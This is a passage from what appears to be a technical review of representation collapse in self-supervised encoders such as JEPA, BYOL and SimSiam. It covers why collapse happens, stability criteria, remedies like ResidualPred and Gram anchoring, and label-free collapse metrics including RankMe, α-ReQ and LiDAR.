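All these results fit the rule that whether training keeps a feature depends on how well that feature predicts itself. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) found a case where the rule fails in *Predictive Closure*. They trained JEPAs on collages of two images and a traffic light. At every step, one image stayed and a new one replaced the other, while the light changed at random. In some versions the light often determined which image would be replaced, and in others it had little or no influence.

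The light's next colour was equally unpredictable in every version, so its regression coefficient was always zero. But the more often the light's colour determined the replacement, the better a probe could read that colour from the embeddings. Pendharkar's patch, by contrast, did not help predict anything else in the image.

Levy and colleagues prove that the encoder of an ideally trained JEPA with an anti-collapse term keeps the set of features whose present values together carry the most information about the set's future values, out of all the sets that fit in the embedding. Features therefore compete as groups. In one experiment, two pairs of images competed for a three-dimensional embedding. Strengthening the link within one pair made the other pair harder to read from the embedding, even though the other pair had not changed.

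Littwin and colleagues assume that no feature helps to predict another, so their model excludes such cases. A more general linear model wouldn't be enough here either, because the light's effect depends on which images are present.

### How far the linear result carries over

The linear model is a good guide to which features training might lose. It correctly predicts that changing noise disappears, that fixed backgrounds survive, and that a coin-flip signal is lost even if a task depends on it alone. The exception is features that help to predict others, which are probably common in natural images and videos.

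A linear network is a poor guide to how much of a feature survives. Even a small weight preserves the feature there, because a later classifier can scale it back up. But Karmann and colleagues' networks lost the ball so thoroughly that even a nonlinear probe could not recover it. One possible reason is that their anti-collapse term rewards filling the whole embedding, and slow features can fill it with little prediction error.

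None of these nonlinear tests checked the most specific prediction, that suppression grows as a power of the encoder's depth. They also mostly used JEPAs with explicit anti-collapse terms, in small artificial settings, whereas the linear theory describes training with a stop-gradient alone. In the video encoder that Ponce and colleagues trained without such a term, the weights never settled, so a formula for final weights may not apply to it. For BYOL and SimSiam on photographs, there is good reason to expect a bias towards features that persist between views, but its size is unknown.

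## When does training collapse after all?

An encoder that loses information about a moving ball may otherwise be healthy, with embeddings that fill the available space. Other runs fail more broadly, and researchers tend to call all of those failures collapse, although complete collapse is only one of three kinds. In partial collapse, the loss looks good, but the embeddings stop using some dimensions or lose one kind of information. In divergence, the loss or the weights grow out of control, and the embeddings need not merge at all.

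### Small networks on large datasets

SimSiam's best-known results come from a ResNet-50. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, trained smaller networks on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, SimSiam's accuracy in linear evaluation fell from 68.1% to 30.0%, while BYOL fell from 66.5% to 47.6% and the contrastive method MoCo-v3 fell from 66.4% to 53.8%. A ResNet-18 can therefore learn far more from ImageNet than it does with SimSiam. SimSiam also works well with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the problem seems to be the combination of a small network and a large, varied dataset.

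To test this, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps. They scored the embeddings with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training images. ResNet-18 did best with 5% of the data and ResNet-34 with 10%, and adding more data beyond that made the embeddings worse.

This did not show up in the loss, which kept falling on both the full training set and unseen images as the networks trained on more data. The networks were not overfitting either, since the two losses were almost identical whenever training used at least 10% of ImageNet.

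The number of parameters didn't predict which networks would fail.

| Network | Parameters | Embedding size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, narrow (ResNet-18) | 11.7 million | 512 | 30.0% |
| 34 layers, narrow (ResNet-34) | 21.8 million | 512 | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, narrow | 31.9 million | 512 | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, wide | 16.0 million | 2,048 | 61.7% |
| 26 layers, twice as wide | 39.6 million | 2,048 | 62.6% |
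| 50 layers, wide (ResNet-50) | 25.6 million | 2,048 | 68.1% |

Li, Efros and Pathak conclude that width matters more than depth. They suspect that each extra narrow layer is another place where information can be lost. The table doesn't fully support the claim about width, because the wide networks also have embeddings four times as large. Doubling the width without changing the embedding size added only 0.9 points. All the networks also used settings chosen for a ResNet-50, and different settings might have prevented collapse in some of the small ones.

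### A measure of partial collapse

The small networks had partially collapsed. In a ResNet-18 trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, about 80 of the embeddings' 512 singular values had dropped to zero, and the smallest 300 shrank as the dataset grew. Chen and He's check, the standard deviation of each coordinate, can miss this kind of collapse because two coordinates may both vary a lot while carrying the same information.

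Li, Efros and Pathak therefore sort the singular values from largest to smallest, σ₁ to σ_d, and compute how quickly their running total approaches the full sum:

AUC = (1/d) Σᵢ (σ₁ + … + σᵢ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Suppose an embedding has four dimensions. If its singular values are all equal, the running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the AUC is 0.625. If they are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, the totals are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, and the AUC is 0.925. With hundreds of dimensions, the AUC ranges from about 0.5 for an even spread to 1 for embeddings that lie along a single line.

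A low AUC alone doesn't make a good encoder. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of ImageNet showed no collapse, but the one trained on 5% was more accurate despite a slight collapse, probably because its loss was much lower. Across 22 SimSiam models, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, the AUC alone 21%, and a weighted sum of the two 95%.

Both quantities can be computed without labels, so engineers could use them to choose between models. The 95% is probably optimistic, though, because Li, Efros and Pathak fitted the weights to the same 22 models, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-34s trained with SimSiam. Fitting the weights also required accuracies measured with labels.

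### Training on one part of the data at a time

Networks trained on little data did not collapse, so Li, Efros and Pathak changed only the order of the images. In single-pass training, they split ImageNet into 100 random parts, trained intensively on one part, discarded it and moved on to the next. In cumulative training, they kept the earlier parts and added new ones. Their hybrid method used single-pass training for the first 40 parts, then switched to ordinary training on the whole dataset. Every method used the same number of training steps.

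| Order of the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| Cumulative | 33.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Single pass | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| Hybrid | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

Single-pass training prevented collapse in the two small networks. It harmed the ResNet-50, which had not collapsed without it and now forgot earlier images. In the hybrid runs, the AUC started to rise right after the switch to ordinary training, but the networks recovered and ended with the best scores. Li, Efros and Pathak don't know why the method works. It may work because a small network can fit a small part of the data well. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* traces collapse to data that a network can't fit, but its theory describes training without a stop-gradient, and SimSiam uses one.

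BYOL did not collapse even in a ResNet-18, though single-pass training lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 44.2%. The moving average apparently protects smaller networks from collapse, although it seemed optional in experiments with a ResNet-50.

### Training without weight decay

Removing weight decay did not cause collapse in either of two studies. Grill and colleagues report that BYOL diverges without it. When Tian and colleagues removed weight decay from a BYOL-style network on STL-10, accuracy dropped only from 74.5% to about 71%.

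The linear model predicts the milder result, because its modes settle at finite sizes even without weight decay. BYOL's divergence probably comes from something the model leaves out, most likely the combination of batch normalisation and BYOL's optimiser, LARS. Doubling the weights that feed a batch normalisation layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the loss doesn't limit their size. The gradient of these weights is perpendicular to them, so each step makes them slightly longer. Under the ordinary gradient descent that Tian and colleagues used, longer weights receive smaller gradients, which slows their growth. LARS makes each layer's step proportional to the length of its weights, so the growth compounds unless weight decay counteracts it.

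This explanation is untested. The two experiments also differed in their datasets, networks and predictors, any of which could matter.

Too much weight decay causes the opposite failure, in which modes shrink to zero. The threshold depends on the other forces acting on the encoder near the collapsed state.

### Drive and decay near the collapsed state

De Melo Costa and colleagues work out these forces for a linear JEPA. Its encoder W receives a context view x₁, which is an input x with a random selection of its features set to zero. The target encoder W_a receives the whole of x, and a second random mask hides some coordinates of its output. With a predictor W_p, very small steps and no weight decay, the two encoders follow

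dW/dt = W_pᵀMW_aC − W_pᵀW_pWA

dW_a/dt = β(W − W_a)

A is the covariance matrix of the context view, C contains the covariances between the whole input and the context view, M is the average output mask, and β is the speed of the moving average.

Complete collapse means W = W_a = 0, and both rates are then zero. Whether the encoder stays there depends on what happens to a small disturbance. If the predictor is held fixed, the equations are linear and need no further approximation. If A and C share their eigenvectors, and so do W_pᵀW_p and W_pᵀM, the equations separate into modes. For one mode with encoder weight w, target weight v and no output mask, they become

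dw/dt = gv − dw

dv/dt = β(w − v)

The driving force is g = cp and the decaying force is d = ap², where p is the predictor's value, a is the context view's variance and c is its covariance with the target view. A solution that grows or shrinks at the rate λ must satisfy

λ² + (β + d)λ + β(d − g) = 0

The product of the two solutions is β(d − g). If g is greater than d, this product is negative, so one solution is positive and the disturbance grows. If g is smaller than d, both solutions are negative or have negative real parts, and the disturbance dies out. The mode therefore escapes if the ratio

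μ = g/d = c/(ap)

is greater than 1.

A larger predictor therefore lowers μ. The target contributes to the drive without passing through the predictor, whereas the encoder's output passes through it and the gradient then passes back through it. The next table uses the variance of 1.25 and covariance of 1 from the earlier example.

| Predictor p | Drive g | Decay d | μ | Growth rate, β = 1 | Growth rate, β = 0.1 |
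|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | +0.148 | +0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 0.5 | −0.424 | −0.049 |

The moving average changes only the speed of escape or collapse, because β is a positive factor in the product β(d − g). A slower moving average delays escape in the first row and collapse in the last. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists the moving average among the mechanisms that shift μ.

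With weight decay η, the condition becomes

μ > 1 + η/d

This produces the lower limit on the predictor's size described earlier, because d shrinks with the square of p.

### Masking can help one mode and harm another

De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that hiding more of the input lowers μ, but their covariance formulas give a more mixed result. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let k be the probability that the context view keeps a feature. For the direction the features share, c/a is 1.5/(1 + 0.5k). For their difference, it is 0.5/(1 − 0.5k). With a predictor of 0.7, the ratios are as follows:

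| Share of input kept | μ, shared direction | μ, difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 1.95 | 0.79 |

Heavy masking helps the shared direction escape but makes the difference direction collapse. The encoder learns something with either heavy or light masking, but it uses fewer dimensions with heavy masking. Experiments show a similar pattern. Among linear models with small predictors, heavy masking gave a higher median μ at the start (2.46, versus 1.76 with light masking) but a lower final effective rank (4.6 versus 16.3).

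### Predicting the rank of an embedding

Each mode pairs one direction in the data with one direction in the predictor. De Melo Costa and colleagues predict how many dimensions an embedding can use by counting the distinct data directions and distinct predictor directions among the modes with μ above 1. The smaller count limits the rank of the part of the encoder that grows.

The count is an upper limit, and the final rank of a trained network can be much lower. If the predictor stayed fixed indefinitely, the fastest-growing mode would outgrow all the others and the effective rank would approach 1.

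They tested the match with linear encoders on three tabular datasets. For each dataset, they ran every combination of nine predictor scales from 0.0001 to 10, ten shares of visible input and three random seeds. Of the 810 runs, 804 finished. Each run trained the predictor along with the encoder for 40 epochs.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Correlation between predicted and observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
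| Helena | 27 | 100 | 0.91 |
| ALOI | 128 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Jannis | 54 | 4 | 0.62 |

These Spearman correlations compare the order of the runs, not the exact ranks. The result on Jannis may be weaker because the dataset's strongest directions have almost equal variances and so mix easily. De Melo Costa and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they have only three datasets.

The result on ALOI also depends on how the calculation treats drives that are negative or complex, as some are in real models. The headline correlations use their absolute values. With signed values, which are closer to the theory, the correlation on ALOI falls to 0.67, while the other two hardly change.

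A further test checked the criterion while the predictor was learning. While the encoder is near zero, the predictor barely moves, because the encoder's weights appear twice as factors in its update. When both networks had the same learning rate, the starting value of μ correctly separated escape from collapse in all 104 simulations. When the predictor learned ten times as fast, the starting value was right in 102 of 104, and both errors were borderline cases.

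The loss can't replace such a calculation. On Helena, with 40% of the input visible, raising the predictor's scale from 0.01 to 1 lowered the final loss from 0.0087 to 0.00003, but accuracy fell from 24.3% to 6.9% and the effective rank fell from 2.0 to 1.0.

In nonlinear networks, the threshold of 1 is less reliable. De Melo Costa and colleagues also trained T-JEPA, a transformer model for tables, on Jannis. In the runs with the heaviest masking and small predictors, at least three quarters of the measured ratios started below 1, but the embeddings still reached an effective rank of 17. With larger predictors, the embeddings collapsed, as the theory predicts.

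### A predictor that starts near the identity

A transformer predictor has no single scale to reduce. It processes an image as a sequence of patches, called tokens, and its attention layers set how much each token takes from the others. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so each token receives roughly the average of all tokens. In the linear approximation, the predictor can at that point strengthen only the one pattern that all tokens share.

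In ResidualPred, De Melo Costa and colleagues add a constant b to each token's attention score for itself. If there are n tokens and the other scores are close to zero, the share of attention that a token gives itself is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵇ)

For 54 tokens, this is 1.9% without the constant and 99.8% with b = 10. In image models, only the visible tokens get the constant, because the placeholders for hidden patches need information from the visible ones. Training can adjust the constant separately for each attention head.

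On CIFAR-100, the change raised accuracy after 300 epochs from 46.9% to 50.4%. Starting the other sublayers of the predictor at zero, which also brings the predictor closer to the identity, had almost no effect. In short 30-epoch runs on ImageNet with small images, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 31.7% and effective rank from 107 to 189. The advantage shrank when training lasted three times as long.

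These gains don't show that the linear theory explains image models. Even in a linear model, starting the predictor at the identity doesn't guarantee that training avoids collapse. With the variance of 1.25 and covariance of 1 used above, an identity predictor (p = 1) gives μ = 0.8, and the mode collapses. This is consistent with Richemond and colleagues' finding that a linear BYOL predictor learned nothing when it started at the identity. In a masked model, μ can exceed 1 because the target view contains features that the context view lacks.

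Freezing ResidualPred at its starting weights also made the embeddings collapse, so the predictor still has to learn. Measurements at the start didn't distinguish it from an ordinary predictor, but after a few steps of training the predictor alone, its measured drive was higher than the ordinary predictor's in all nine comparisons.

De Melo Costa and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They prove the criterion only for linear models and extend it to attention by analogy. The criterion describes only the start of training. Nobody has tested ResidualPred with the full training recipe on ImageNet. In tabular settings where the theory predicts collapse, ResidualPred prevented it in some runs but not others, depending on the random seed.

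### Early collapse and collapse that retrieval tests miss

Some collapses are temporary. *GeoJEPA* (2025), a paper on map data, reports that Thimonier and colleagues found that a JEPA for tabular data collapsed soon after training began, then recovered before converging. A run stopped during the collapse would look like a failure.

In other cases, collapse worsens steadily. In a text JEPA studied in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), activations shrank throughout training and their remaining variation became concentrated in a few dimensions. The model used a moving-average target, which the paper notes does not constrain the embeddings' variance.

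Partial collapse can even improve prediction accuracy. *JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a model to imitate demonstrated actions while predicting future embeddings. Without the loss on actions, the model's embeddings collapsed into 24 dimensions. Its predictions then matched the correct future embedding 97.6% of the time, compared with 52.5% in the normal run, perhaps because the future was easier to predict in so few dimensions.

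### Large models that lose fine detail

In the largest runs, training can go well for a long time before one kind of information deteriorates. Siméoni and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 for a million steps at a constant learning rate. Its accuracy at classifying whole images kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at segmentation, which requires labelling each part of an image. Its segmentation performance eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation also declined in a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

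The patch embeddings had become less local. Each grew more similar to the embedding of the whole image, and the embeddings of unrelated patches grew more similar to each other. The loss already included a term that spreads embeddings apart within a batch, but it did not preserve detail within an image.

The repair, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the network. Let X be a matrix whose rows are the current patch embeddings of an image, each scaled to length 1, and let G be the same matrix from the earlier copy. The added loss is

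‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

The entries of XXᵀ are the similarities between pairs of patches. The embeddings can still change as long as those similarities stay close to the earlier ones. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and it still repaired patch embeddings that had badly degraded. *HERO* (2026), which describes an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same method and takes the earlier similarities from a copy of the encoder at step 200,000.

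Wei, Sun and Zhao (*Human-JEPA*, 2026) found a more abrupt failure when they continued training Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of people. For the first 90 epochs, a plain version of this training scored about the same as a protected one on a test of labelling clothing and body parts. Over the next 40 epochs, the plain version's score collapsed while its loss kept falling. By the end, the network could barely locate people's joints, but it still recognised most actions.

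One protection they tried takes the targets for visible patches from a frozen copy of the starting network, and the other adds training on still images. All the trained networks in this table had to predict hidden blocks of the video.

| Frozen copy | Still images | Pose score | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | | 0.614 | 70.8% |
| No | No | 0.110 | 66.5% |
| No | Yes | 0.626 | 65.4% |
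| Yes | No | 0.554 | 61.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.628 | 65.6% |

Either protection prevented the sudden collapse, but with the frozen copy alone the pose score still fell gradually. The loss of action accuracy had a different cause. It nearly disappeared when Wei and colleagues hid the second half of each clip instead of blocks throughout it.

Lowering the learning rate made the collapse worse. Without the frozen copy, the score for labelling clothing and body parts fell from 0.52 at a rate of 0.0001 to 0.33 at 0.00001, even though the training loss was lower at the lower rate. Wei and colleagues suspect that the predictor, which started from random weights, learns slowly at a low rate and so passes misleading gradients to the encoder for longer. This fits the finding that BYOL without a moving average needed a fast predictor, but changing only the predictor's rate would test the explanation more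 directly.

Not every loss of detail builds up late in training. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of four sizes trained with and without iBOT, the part of DINOv3's loss that predicts the embeddings of hidden patches. In the two smaller networks, iBOT made it harder to match a patch to the same place in another view. In the two larger ones, matching was as good or better with iBOT, but a linear model recovered less colour and texture from the final layer. The effect of Gram anchoring also varied by network. It improved matching in one and the recovery of colour and texture in another.

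The effective rank of the patch embeddings fell at all four sizes, even though the larger networks became slightly better at tracking objects through video. A lower rank can therefore accompany better performance on a task that depends on local detail.

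## How can collapse be detected without labels?

The most reliable test for collapse is to train a classifier on the embeddings, but this requires labels, and engineers often choose self-supervised learning because they have few labels. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that need only the embeddings. The simplest detect complete collapse and better ones detect dimensional collapse, but an encoder can pass all of these tests and still lose information it once had.

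### Why the loss can't serve

A constant encoder has the lowest possible loss, so a falling loss can mean that the predictor is improving or that the embeddings are becoming trivially easy to predict. De Melo Costa and colleagues give an example from T-JEPA in which the version with the lower loss was less accurate by about 15 percentage points. In one group of runs on Jannis and Helena, the standard version ended with a loss of 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 (down from 7.1 at the start) and an accuracy of 28.2%. With the ResidualPred predictor, the loss was 0.457, the effective rank 12.5 and the accuracy 43.3%.

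A high loss doesn't show that training is working either, since SimSiam with a frozen predictor had a high loss and learned almost nothing. A sharp early drop in the loss doesn't necessarily mean collapse. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which trains JEPAs on heart signals, reports that the loss fell sharply in the first epochs, to 0.0007 in one part of the model, and then rose again. The paper calls this pattern typical of JEPAs and treats a tiny loss as evidence of collapse only if it stays tiny.

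Even with an anti-collapse term, the total loss doesn't reliably reveal collapse. According to *UWM-JEPA* (2026), it levels off near the same nonzero value whether or not the encoder has collapsed. Logging the prediction error and the penalty separately helps, because complete collapse makes the prediction error very small and a variance penalty large.

### The spread of each coordinate

Chen and He check for collapse by measuring the standard deviation of each coordinate, or channel, of the normalised embeddings, which falls to 0 under complete collapse. The healthy value is about 1/√d, assuming that the d coordinates start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. An embedding's length is then about √d, and normalising divides each coordinate by that length.

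A standard deviation of 1/√d in each channel doesn't prove that the embeddings use all d dimensions. Suppose every embedding is (s, s, s, s)/2, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each channel is then 0.5 or −0.5, so its standard deviation is the expected 1/√4 = 0.5, even though all the embeddings lie on one line.

This limitation is general. Zhang and colleagues show that when embeddings have length 1, the variances of their channels add up to 1 − ‖o‖², where o is the mean embedding. If the mean is zero, the average variance over the d channels is 1/d, however few dimensions the embeddings use. The check therefore measures only the length of the mean embedding.

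*Arti-JEPA* (2026), which adapts V-JEPA 2 to MRI films of people speaking, also logs the average absolute cosine between the embeddings of different clips. In the example above, this average is 1, because any two embeddings point in the same or opposite directions. The ordinary average cosine would be about 0 and so not reveal the collapse.

### Effective rank

To compute the effective rank, let σ₁ to σ_d be the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. Then

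p_i = σ_i / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The sum is the entropy of the shares p_i. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. For singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the entropy is 0.64, and the effective rank is 1.9 out of 4. The ordinary rank, which counts nonzero singular values, is 3, but rounding errors could raise it to 4.

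Published values are hard to compare because the conventions differ. Some programs use the squared singular values, which lowers the result in this example to 1.2. Some subtract the mean embedding first, and the next table shows why that matters, using four artificial sets of four-dimensional embeddings.

| Embeddings | Channel std after scaling to length 1 | Effective rank, mean removed | Effective rank, mean kept | Average absolute cosine |
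|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly in all directions | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.42 |
| (s, s, s, s)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A constant plus a tiny, even scatter | Near 0 | 4 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| A constant | 0 | Undefined | 1 | 1 |

The third set has almost completely collapsed, but its effective rank is perfect once the mean is removed, because the formula ignores the size of the scatter. *SADL* (2026) reports effective rank together with the average cosine, the scale of the embeddings and the prediction error.

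### RankMe and α-ReQ

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between training runs. It is computed on the projector's outputs without subtracting their mean, and 25,600 images are enough to estimate it accurately. The rationale is that a linear classifier can't increase the rank of its inputs, so embeddings that span too few dimensions limit how well it can separate many classes.

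Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models from five methods, which did not include BYOL or SimSiam. They varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, and kept the model with the highest RankMe. On average, these models were less than half a point less accurate on ImageNet than models chosen using labels. When they computed RankMe on the projector's outputs, the largest gap among nine choices was 1.3 points. They warn that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and that RankMe should compare only runs of the same method.

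Also in 2022, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, proposed measuring how fast the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix decline. In many networks the j-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to

j^(−α)

All the eigenvalues are equal when α = 0. When α = 2, the tenth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first, so most of the variance lies in a few dimensions. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques give an α of about 1, and Agrawal and colleagues argue that a value near 1 is also best for networks. A larger α slows the training of a classifier on the embeddings, and a smaller one raises the upper bound on the classifier's error on new data.

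Across layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet, α had a correlation of magnitude 0.92 with accuracy on STL-10. But both quantities change with depth, so this is weaker evidence that α can help choose between two finished encoders. The tests on Barlow Twins are closer to that use, and in them α tracked accuracy across many settings while the loss did not. Computing α on ImageNet took 4 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for a linear classifier.

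Later tests of α were less favourable. When Garrido and colleagues used it to choose a learning rate for VICReg, they got a model with 36.2% accuracy, while choosing with RankMe gave the best model, at 59.7%. They also found that the eigenvalues of projector outputs don't follow the assumed power law. The estimate of α depends on which eigenvalues are included in the fit.

### LiDAR

A high effective rank can come from noise. If an encoder records the random tint of each view along a separate direction, that direction counts as much as one that separates dogs from lorries. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, address this by treating each image as its own class. They embed many views of each image and compute two covariance matrices. Σ_b describes how the images' average embeddings differ from each other, and Σ_w describes how the views of one image differ around their average.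 LiDAR is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of

Σ_w^(−½) Σ_b Σ_w^(−½)

Suppose an embedding has three directions, each with a total variance of 1. In two of them, 0.9 of the variance lies between images and 0.1 within them. In the third, only 0.01 lies between images, and the rest is noise within them. The ordinary effective rank is 3. LiDAR instead uses the ratios of between-image to within-image variance as its eigenvalues. These are 9, 9 and 0.01, which give an effective rank of 2.0, so the noisy direction adds almost nothing.

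Thilak and colleagues compared the measures with linear evaluation on ImageNet. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The middle column shows RankMe computed on altered views instead of clean images.

| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe on views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings from a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
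| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

I-JEPA and data2vec, which predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an input, are the closest of these to BYOL because they train against a moving-average target. In the grid searches, choosing by RankMe lowered accuracy by 14 points for I-JEPA and 12 for data2vec, far more than in Garrido and colleagues' tests. Choosing by LiDAR lowered it by 3 points for I-JEPA and 1 for data2vec.

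I-JEPA's effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, while accuracy peaked much later. LiDAR started low and climbed along with accuracy. In the grid search, LiDAR also worked better on the online encoder than on the target encoder (0.82 against 0.68).

LiDAR is also unreliable in some cases. Its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative for VICReg's large projector outputs, and its value depends on how each method makes views, so it can't easily be used to compare methods. Because the formula uses only each eigenvalue's share of the total, LiDAR would also be at its maximum if noise swamped every direction equally. The prediction error should be high in that case, so it helps to check both. Li, Efros and Pathak similarly combined the loss with their own measure of spread.

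### Tests on 260 models

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compares seven measures with accuracy on six datasets, using 260 vision models. RankMe's correlation with accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46 across all the models. Within a single type of network it was much stronger, and significant in 23 of 24 cases, which supports Garrido and colleagues' warning against comparing unlike models. The results gave little support to the idea that α should be near 1, since among models with α below 1, accuracy fell as α approached 1 on three datasets.

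For the 32 self-supervised models, the correlations were as follows.

| Measure | Lowest and highest correlation | Significant on |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | −0.18 to 0.62 | 2 of 6 datasets |
| Sum of eigenvalues divided by the largest | 0.37 to 0.89 | 6 of 6 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.91 to −0.25 | 5 of 6 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.88 to 0.28 | 5 of 6 |

Self-Cluster is 0 if the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere and 1 if they coincide. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers would locate an embedding on the curved surface where the embeddings lie. For each of N embeddings, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimate is

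N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

Low intrinsic dimension was associated with high accuracy, and Arputharaj and colleagues call it the most reliable measure overall. But it would be a poor way to detect collapse, because embeddings that had collapsed onto a line would score about 1, which would count as an excellent result. The study used released models, which presumably worked well enough to publish, so its results provide little evidence about detecting failed runs.

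### Losing features while the signals improve

All these validations compare different models. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether the measures show when a single run gets worse. Kakati trained small transformers on simulated images of particle showers, each generated from three known numbers, two for the shower's shape and one for its energy. The training used LeJEPA, whose loss matches views and pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to recover the three numbers from the frozen embeddings and scored it by the average R², which is 1 for perfect recovery.

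In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the score rose and then fell abruptly, ending 0.14 to 0.28 below its peak. Meanwhile the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. The rank still rose in 11 of 13 declining runs when the mean was removed before computing it. Each encoder had lost one combination of the three numbers, but the others could still be read from it. Of eleven label-free signals, eight gave better values for the declining runs than for the runs that did not decline.

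Kakati also applied three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. Checkpoints chosen by the loss, RankMe or LiDAR fell short by a median of 0.21 in R², no better than the last checkpoint.

The evidence comes from one simulator and small encoders, and LeJEPA has an explicit anti-collapse term, so the results don't show how often BYOL would fail this way. The information might also survive in a form the readouts couldn't detect, although two nonlinear readouts showed the same decline.

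Unlike the loss of a feature in Kakati's networks, a loss of dimensions does show up in effective rank. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), a network trained to match only the last layer of a moving-average target began to deteriorate around epoch 1,000. Its effective rank and accuracy dropped sharply, even though its loss kept falling steadily.

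### What to log, and how early a warning comes

A practical log would contain the prediction error, the scale of the embeddings, their channel standard deviation after scaling to length 1, their average absolute cosine, and their effective rank after subtracting the mean. All of these take little compute. LiDAR needs many views per image, so it is better suited to occasional checkpoints. For I-JEPA, Thilak and colleagues used 50 views of each of 1,000 images.

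The images used to measure collapse should be the same at every check and should not come from the training set. In the text model from *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, the effective rank rose to about 500 on training data but fell to 1.57 on unseen data. *JEPA Policy* used fixed sets of 4,096 samples to check 84 checkpoints.

A fixed threshold can mistake a working network for a collapsed one. At the start of *Arti-JEPA*'s training, the average absolute cosine was 0.995, which looks like collapse, but the network was a working V-JEPA 2 model that had not yet been trained on films like *Arti-JEPA*'s. The value fell to 0.39 by epoch 21. In one run it later rose again to 0.63, which suggests collapse, even though the effective rank doubled from 33 to 68, which suggests progress. A healthy run with the same settings is a better reference than a fixed threshold. *SADL* flagged runs whose effective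 rank fell below half that of a healthy run at the same epoch.

Complete collapse shows up almost at once, as it did in SimSiam without a stop-gradient. For slower failures, these measures detect damage but don't predict it. The drop in rank around epoch 1,000 came no earlier than the drop in accuracy. De Melo Costa and colleagues' calculation at initialisation can predict collapse, but its threshold is reliable only for linear models.

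### What no label-free measure can establish

None of these measures can show that the embeddings are useful. To show why, Agrawal and colleagues imagine shuffling a good encoder's embeddings among the images, so that a photograph of a dog gets the embedding of a lorry. The singular values stay the same, but a linear classifier can no longer learn the classes.

If the embeddings are shuffled among photographs but all views of each photograph move together, the singular values and the relations between views stay the same, and so do LiDAR and the prediction error. No measure that uses only the embeddings and the knowledge of which views belong together can detect the shuffle. A real network is unlikely to learn such a shuffle, but it can learn stable features that are irrelevant to a task, as Pendharkar's JEPA did when it missed the patch that determined the reward.

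Effective rank doesn't depend only on the information in an embedding. Thilak and colleagues point out that multiplying the embeddings by a matrix can change their spectrum arbitrarily. Stretching the weak directions of the (8, 1, 1, 0) example raises its effective rank from 1.9 to 3, but this doesn't help an unrestricted linear classifier, which could do the same stretching itself. LiDAR avoids this problem because an invertible matrix changes Σ_b and Σ_w together and leaves the eigenvalues essentially unchanged.

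With a few labels, engineers can therefore check whether the embeddings contain specific information, which the other measures can't show. *UWM-JEPA* tests for collapse with a form of linear evaluation that needs only a small labelled set. A good score proves that the embeddings contain the labelled information. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have lost only that information and kept the rest.

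## Is it safer to write the anti-collapse condition into the loss?

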